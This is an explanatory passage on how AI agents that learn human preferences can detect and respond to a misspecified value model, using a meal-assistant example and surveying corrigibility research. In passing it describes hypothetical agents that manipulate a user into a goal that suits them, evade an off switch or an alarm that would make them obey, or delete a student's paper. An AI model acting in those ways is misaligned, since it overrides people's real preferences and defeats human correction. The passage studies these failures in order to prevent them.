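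| Systematic bias, such as the false allergy | On salty meals | Few change until she learns the facts | Agree if they share the bias | Errors only where the bias applies | May be sincere but false |
| Changed preferences | On salty meals after a certain date | Few change | Mostly unaffected | Few errors | May mention the change |
| Manipulation | On whatever the influence targeted | May change once the influence ends | Agree if exposed to it | Few errors on other subjects | May repeat the message |
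| Missing feature | On salty meals throughout | Few change | Agree if they share the taste | Few errors | May name salt |

The rows for a systematic bias and a missing feature are the most alike, and the assistant can tell the two problems apart only by using facts about the meals. Both problems can also be present at once. Even if this user rejected meals because of a false belief, an assistant with no salt feature still has an inadequate hypothesis space, because another user may really dislike salt.

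A change in behaviour need not mean a change in preferences. A new cook may reject slow recipes until she learns how to make them, even though she wants the same food throughout. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer what such a person wants. It concludes that her gradual improvement isn't enough to reveal all her preferences, because an observer also has to see how she ranks the options she ends up avoiding.

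Manipulation is particularly difficult because the agent may be responsible for it. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent that can either leave a person alone or push her into pursuing a goal of the agent's choosing. Her behaviour afterwards fits two explanations equally well: she now wants the new goal, or she still wants what she wanted before but can no longer pursue it. If the new goal is easy to satisfy, pushing her can have a higher expected value than leaving her alone, even when the agent gives the first explanation only a small probability.

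A meal assistant could do something similar by advertising salty soup until its user ordered it, then counting the orders as proof that she liked it. Comparing her choices with those she made before the advertising would help, if the assistant kept a record of its own influence. But Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that there is no natural baseline for separating influence from help. By their measure, even failing to correct a person's mistakes counts as overriding her preferences.

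### Explaining away every correction

An agent that allows for more kinds of human error can more easily dismiss a correction as a mistake. In the simulations by Shah and colleagues, the learner that could fit any model of how the demonstrator planned earned 3 per cent of the possible reward, yet it predicted behaviour well. For the demonstrator who made no mistakes, it predicted 72 per cent of actions on grids with new walls, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started from a model of good planning. A check of predictive accuracy would therefore have favoured the learner that understood almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted.

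A theory of human error is less dangerous if the agent has to state it before seeing the data. Suppose the meal assistant's theory is that its user will be distracted on exactly six of ten evenings, will reject whatever she is offered on those evenings, and will accept everything else. Under this theory, the actual record has a probability of only 1 in 210, because the assistant can't say in advance which evenings those will be. Under the hypothesis that she dislikes salt, the record has a probability of 0.35, which is 73 times as high. The distraction theory fits the record better than the salt hypothesis only if the assistant can choose the six evenings after seeing the record.

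Stating the theory in advance is not always enough. The ice-cream agent could have stated on the first day that the person likes vanilla but has a permanent bias against admitting it, and every later request for chocolate would have fitted that theory. To exclude such theories, a designer can assume that people choose what is better for them more often than not, at least among dishes they have tasted. Skalse and Abate show that the noisy-choice formula still finds the best policies under this condition. The assumption prevents the agent from treating a lifelong pattern of choices as one long mistake, but it also makes a real lifelong mistake, such as the false allergy, look like a preference.

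### Treating every slip as a value

An agent can also take people too literally. Shah and colleagues imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, works through the last few nights and still misses the deadline. An agent that attributes this to a preference for immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. It might then delete the unfinished paper so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

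The meal assistant runs a similar risk once it starts looking for missing features. If its user rejects a lentil stew by tapping the wrong button, some property of that stew, even if only its name, will explain the rejection perfectly. If the assistant added a feature for every such slip, it would fit her whole record but never offer her lentils again. Offering the stew a second time would usually reveal the slip and would take only one dinner.

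A biased correction can still be informative if the learner accounts for the bias. *Human irrationality* describes a person who can try for one of two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person would stay away from the hole whichever reward she preferred, so her behaviour would reveal nothing about her preference. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward she likes more. A learner that accounts for her optimism learns more from her than it would from someone with perfect judgement, but one that assumes she is rational may conclude that she likes danger.

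Even with complete evidence about why a user made a choice, the designer may still have to decide which of her preferences should count. Suppose the user reads the ingredients, accepts that she has no allergy, and still avoids the salty dishes because years of worry have made them unpleasant to her. Her aversion began as a mistake, but it now predicts what she will enjoy. The designer can't tell from her record of acceptances and rejections whether the assistant should plan dinners around the aversion or help her get over it.

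## What the agent should do once it suspects its model

The agent may need several more interactions with the person, or with other people, to find out whether its value model or the person is at fault. Until then, it has to respond to the correction it just received. Researchers have proposed three responses to similar signs that the model may be wrong: the agent can discard the correction, ask about it, or obey it.

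### Discarding, asking and obeying

Bobu and colleagues suggest different responses to the same low β in different settings. When a person and a robot do a job together, such as carrying an object, they think the robot should stop and ask for clarification. When the robot works alone, close to someone who occasionally corrects it, they say it may be appropriate to dismiss a correction it cannot explain and continue. Under the missing-feature test by Milli and colleagues, the robot instead obeys every order once too many orders have made no sense to it.

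The best response depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose the meal assistant proposes a soup, the user rejects it, and the rejection sets off the alarm. If the alarm is true, the value model is wrong and the soup is worth −1 to her. If the alarm is false, she tapped the wrong button and the soup is worth 1. Going without the soup is worth 0. Asking her again tries her patience, which subtracts 0.1, and with β = 2 she then makes the right decision 88 per cent of the time.

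| Response | Alarm true: the value model is wrong | Alarm false: she slipped |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the rejection and order the soup | −1 | 1 |
| Ask her again | −0.22 | 0.78 |
| Obey | 0 | 0 |

The assistant should discard the rejection if the chance of a true alarm is below 22 per cent, ask if it is between 22 and 78 per cent, and obey if it is above 78 per cent.

These limits depend on the stakes. If a wrong value model could mean that the soup is worth −10, asking is better than discarding once the chance of a true alarm passes about 2 per cent. In the original case, if asking reduced the value of the outcome by more than 0.38, it would never be the best response, and the assistant should discard when the chance of a true alarm is below 50 per cent and obey when it is above. A question may well be that much of a burden to someone holding back a moving robot arm.

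The assistant can also obey a correction without learning from it. It can cancel the soup and leave its beliefs about price and time unchanged. This protects the user tonight and avoids the unintended learning that Bobu and colleagues wanted to prevent. It is therefore probably a better default than discarding the rejection altogether, although the assistant still learns nothing about salt.

### Why the response has to be built in

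To use the table, the assistant needs to know what the soup is worth if its value model is wrong, and its hypotheses cannot provide that number. All three gave each of the original ten meals a value of 1.1, and they will give the next such meal the same value whatever the user answers. No answer could change the assistant's plan, so the value of information, which is how much an agent expects an answer to improve its decision, is zero. Since asking reduces the total value by 0.1, an assistant that maximises expected value will not ask. Making the assistant less certain which hypothesis is true would not help, because all three give the meal the same value.

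Estimating β does not solve this by itself. Bobu and colleagues consider a robot that plans with its full joint distribution over preferences and β. If β is 0 under every hypothesis, the robot learns nothing from the person's correction and acts as though she had not made it. In another version, the robot multiplies each hypothesis's costs by β to prioritize the parts of the task it is surest about. If β is 0 under every hypothesis, every plan costs zero, and the robot has no reason to prefer one to another.

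A catch-all hypothesis would give the assistant a reason to check only if someone also assigned a value to each action under that hypothesis. The designer therefore has to write the response as a rule, such as "when the alarm passes this threshold, ask". The designer also has to stop the assistant from evading the rule. Carey's faulty robot would bypass its off switch if it could, and it would have the same reason to avoid setting off an alarm that made it obey.

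### Looking for something without knowing what it is

An agent can at least know that something may be missing from its model. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) studies an agent that is unaware of some of the actions it could take. According to the paper, the agent can search for these actions if it knows that it is unaware of some, but otherwise it ignores them.

The framework extends the Markov decision process, the standard way to describe a task by its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. It adds an action called "explore", which leaves the state unchanged but may reveal a new action. The chance of success depends on how many actions remain undiscovered and how often the agent has already tried. The chance rises with each failed attempt when someone is feeling for the power button on a new phone, because there are fewer places left to look. It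 falls when someone is searching for a proof, because each failure makes it more likely that no proof exists. Failed exploration can also hurt the agent, for example by using up time in a chess game.

For the meal assistant, exploring could mean asking, "What was wrong with it?" If the user has a 10 per cent chance of mentioning salt each time, there is a 90 per cent chance that she will have mentioned it after 22 questions. But suppose she loses patience, so that the chance is 1/4 for the first question, 1/9 for the second, 1/16 for the third and so on. Her first answer is now more likely to mention salt, but the chance that she never mentions it, however often the assistant asks, is exactly one half.

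Halpern and colleagues prove that if an agent's chance of discovering missing actions is too low, no method can guarantee near-optimal behaviour, even if the agent knows that exactly one action is missing and how valuable it is. If the chance is somewhat higher, the agent can learn to behave near-optimally but may need exponential time. If it is higher still, polynomial time is enough. In both of these cases, their algorithm works without being given the number of undiscovered actions.

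Unlike a preference learner, their agent can try a new action and observe the reward. The meal assistant would still have to infer from its user's behaviour how much she minds salt and whether she was right to complain.

### Teaching a robot a new feature

In that framework, exploring is a single step with nothing specified inside it. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, gave a robot arm a concrete way to discover a feature with a person's help:

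1. The robot estimates β from a correction. If β is below a threshold, it asks the person for a set number of "feature traces".
2. For each trace, she moves the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, she starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance.
3. A small neural network learns to give each position a number between 0 and 1 that falls along every trace.
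4. The robot adds the new feature with a weight of 0, returns to the correction it could not explain, and uses it to update the weight. Then it plans a new path.

A few traces provide a lot of training data because the network treats any two positions on a trace as a comparison, using the Bradley–Terry formula. It also learns that all the starting points should score alike, as should all the end points. Ten traces of 20 positions each yield 1,990 comparisons. In tests on a real arm and a user study in simulation, the method needed much less human input than learning from demonstrations of the whole task, and the learned rewards generalised better. Bobu and colleagues later extended the method to cases where people teach every feature separately before they teach the task, and Ngui and colleagues extended it to traces made by moving objects instead of the arm.

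Someone still had to know in advance whether the missing feature involved position or orientation. The raw data contained the positions of the robot's joints and nearby objects, and the orientation of the robot's hand. Training the network on both together was surprisingly difficult because of chance correlations, so the researchers report results for networks trained on only one or the other.

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) compares this approach with a new method that needs no traces. In that comparison, the new method did better whenever a feature was missing, even though the older one received ten traces for each missing feature. The teacher was a simulated human who knew the correct reward.

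The meal assistant's user could provide a trace by ranking a few dishes from saltiest to least salty. If the log included recipes, the assistant could learn a feature for salt and then reinterpret her six rejections. But the method assumes the person is right. Bobu and colleagues argue that someone who has just made a correction presumably knows what she was trying to correct. A user with a mistaken belief about an allergy also knows what she is trying to correct, but she could rank dishes by how much of the allergen she thinks they contain. The assistant would then learn her mistake as a feature.

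### Asking about neglected features

Sometimes the value model has the right feature, but the person has taught it badly. *Robots That Know What to Ask* and *Asking Smarter Questions*, both published in 2026 by Helena Merker, Nick Walker and Andreea Bobu, describe ways to find and fix this problem.

The identification problem also arises for a single feature. If a cup's distance from a laptop varies widely across demonstrations, the demonstrator may not care about that distance, or she may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to control it.

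Features differ in how much variation counts as wide. *Robots That Know What to Ask* therefore simulates demonstrators who attend to every possible combination of features, and records how much each feature varies when they attend to it and when they do not. The robot compares the real demonstrations with these records to find the most probable set of neglected features. A language model first removes features that seem irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then names the neglected features and asks for new demonstrations.

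In simulation, a robot arm started with ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of four relevant features, then received up to five more. The learned reward generally improved faster when the robot asked about the features it had identified than when it asked about random ones. In the study with 12 people described earlier, naming the feature helped, but showing the robot's planned movement did not. Participants who saw the movement often misjudged which feature was the problem. Even so, five people preferred seeing the movement and five preferred hearing the feature named.

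*Asking Smarter Questions* replaces the new demonstrations with easier questions, in which the robot shows two movements and asks which is better. Before asking any, the robot keeps what it learned about well-taught features, forgets what it learned about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. Standard active learning also chooses the most informative questions, but it starts from everything the demonstrations suggested and has to use its early questions to correct the resulting errors.

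| Number of questions | Improvement in reward over standard active learning |
|---|---|
| 4, in the most favourable case | 30.8% |
| 5, average of 20 cases | 13.0% |
| 10, average of 20 cases | 11.3% |

The most favourable case was a simulated kitchen where the demonstrations had neglected two features: the distance to a person and whether a utensil pointed at her. The averages are a better guide to what a designer could expect.

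In a user study, 12 participants answered ten questions in each of two tasks, under four conditions. Revising the robot's beliefs and telling participants which feature to focus on each improved the reward (p < 0.001 for both), and each helped more when combined with the other (p = 0.002). But the researchers told the robot which feature the demonstrations had neglected, so the study tested the robot's questions but not its ability to identify that feature. A robot that wrongly marks a well-taught feature as neglected discards what it learned about that feature.

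Directing people's attention also has a drawback. In simulations with one neglected feature, the reward peaked after a few questions and then fell, because answers about that feature alone did not show how to balance it against the others. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature. Participants rated answering the questions as much less physically demanding than a separate group rated giving demonstrations (3.8 against 31.7), but overall workload did not differ significantly.

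Both methods assume that the robot starts with a list of candidate features, so neither could lead the meal assistant to ask about salt. A language model could write a longer list. A good list for dinners would probably include salt, but it would be less likely to include something personal, such as whether the user's grandmother used to make the dish.

### Adding features in words

People can name features that are not on any list. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), published in October, describes FLEX, a system that edits a robot's features when someone says, for example, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model makes up to three kinds of change:

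- Add: it introduces distance from the laptop as a new feature and writes code to measure it.
- Generalise: it widens the feature to cover other electronic devices.
- Mask: it removes features that no longer seem relevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

Demonstrations then show the robot how much each remaining feature matters.

As part of the first step, the language model tests for a missing feature by judging whether the existing features already cover the complaint, and proposes a new one only if they do not. This test uses the meaning of the correction, whereas β depends only on how well the features fit the person's behaviour. A single complaint about salt could therefore show that price and time do not cover it, even when cheap meals happen to be the unsalted ones and β stays fairly high.

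In seven simulated tests on a grid, FLEX, which used GPT-4o, scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59, and one that could only remove them from a long list scored as low as 0.43. Asking GPT-4o to make all the changes at once gave scores from 0.64 to 0.99. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models might do better, whether they make the changes in separate steps or all at once.

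Twelve people then typed corrections for a simulated robot arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both single-purpose methods at understanding their intent. But the researchers had chosen the preferences in advance and showed participants the desired path, so the study did not test how well people describe their own preferences.

According to the paper, FLEX handles widely shared preferences easily but breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones. For example, if the meal assistant generalised "too salty" to "unhealthy", it might stop offering the fried chicken its user loves. FLEX also assumes that a correction describes what the person really wants. If the user said that a dish contained something she was allergic to, the assistant would add the allergen as a feature. Her claim is factual and could be checked, but none of the three steps involves checking it.

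### Assuming the worst

An agent could also be cautious all the time, so that its safety does not depend on detecting that its model is inadequate. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, describes an idealised agent that plans for the worst of a set of plausible models of the world. Infra-Bayesianism also plans for the worst case. A single number controls how large the set is, and so how pessimistic the agent is. At any step, the agent can hand the decision to a mentor, such as a human.

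Under an assumption about which models the agent considers, a sufficiently pessimistic agent has a high probability of never causing an event that has not happened before. This holds even if its designers did not know how to specify the events that worried them. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as its mentor and hands decisions over to the mentor less and less often.

The worst case an agent considers is only as bad as the worst model in its set. Suppose the meal assistant finds a very cheap salty soup that scores 1.1 for price and 0.2 for speed. Under its three hypotheses, the soup is worth 1.1, 0.65 and 0.2. Even the lowest value is above 0, so a pessimistic assistant with only these hypotheses would order the soup. It would hesitate if it also had a hypothesis under which any dish the user has never accepted is worth −10. But then, after the first ten meals, the only dishes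 it could serve without asking her first would be the four she had accepted.

An agent this cautious must therefore either offer less variety or ask a great many questions. Preference learning adds a further difficulty, because the agent in the paper receives its rewards directly and is uncertain only about how the world works. A model of the user's values can be wrong about a dish she has accepted many times, perhaps out of politeness, and relying on precedent does not protect against that error.

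### Putting deference first

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi, describes an agent whose deference to humans does not depend on its beliefs about their preferences. The agent scores its behaviour separately for deferring to humans, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task, in that order of priority. The weights differ enough that success at the task cannot compensate for a failure to defer.

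In the one-step version, waiting for human approval scores 1 for deference, and acting without it scores −1. If the task reward always lies between −B and B, acting at once can improve it by at most 2B, so a large enough weight on deference always makes waiting better. The exact condition is

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

where α₁ is the weight on deference, α₃ on truthfulness, α₄ on avoiding irreversible effects and α₅ on the task.

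The overconfident meal assistant described earlier expected 0.97 from ordering a soup at once and 0.87 from asking. If the task has a weight of 1, a deference weight above 0.06 makes the assistant ask, even if it is completely certain that the user will like the soup. The assistant does not have to detect that its value model is wrong or decide who is at fault.

This security has a drawback even when the value model is right, because the assistant accepts every refusal, including mistaken ones. With β = 2, the user mistakenly refuses 12 per cent of the dishes that are worth 1 to her. If she wrongly believes that she is allergic to a food she would have enjoyed, the assistant will never serve it to her.

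Nayebi proves that an agent can meet the conditions for deference and still leave people worse off on average. To guarantee a net benefit, Nayebi assumes that the human stops the agent whenever her evidence suggests that its action would be worse than shutting down, and that shutting down does no harm on average.

In practice, engineers would also have to train the agent to estimate its five scores. Nayebi shows that the bound on the probability of failure grows in proportion to the errors in the scores and in the agent's planning. If an attacker altered the agent, no general procedure could determine whether it would ever misbehave, although an auditor could check its behaviour over a limited number of steps.

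An agent that only defers also keeps its faulty value model. The meal assistant would cancel each salty dinner its user refused but keep proposing others. If she got tired of refusing and began approving whatever it suggested, Nayebi's guarantee of a net benefit would no longer apply.
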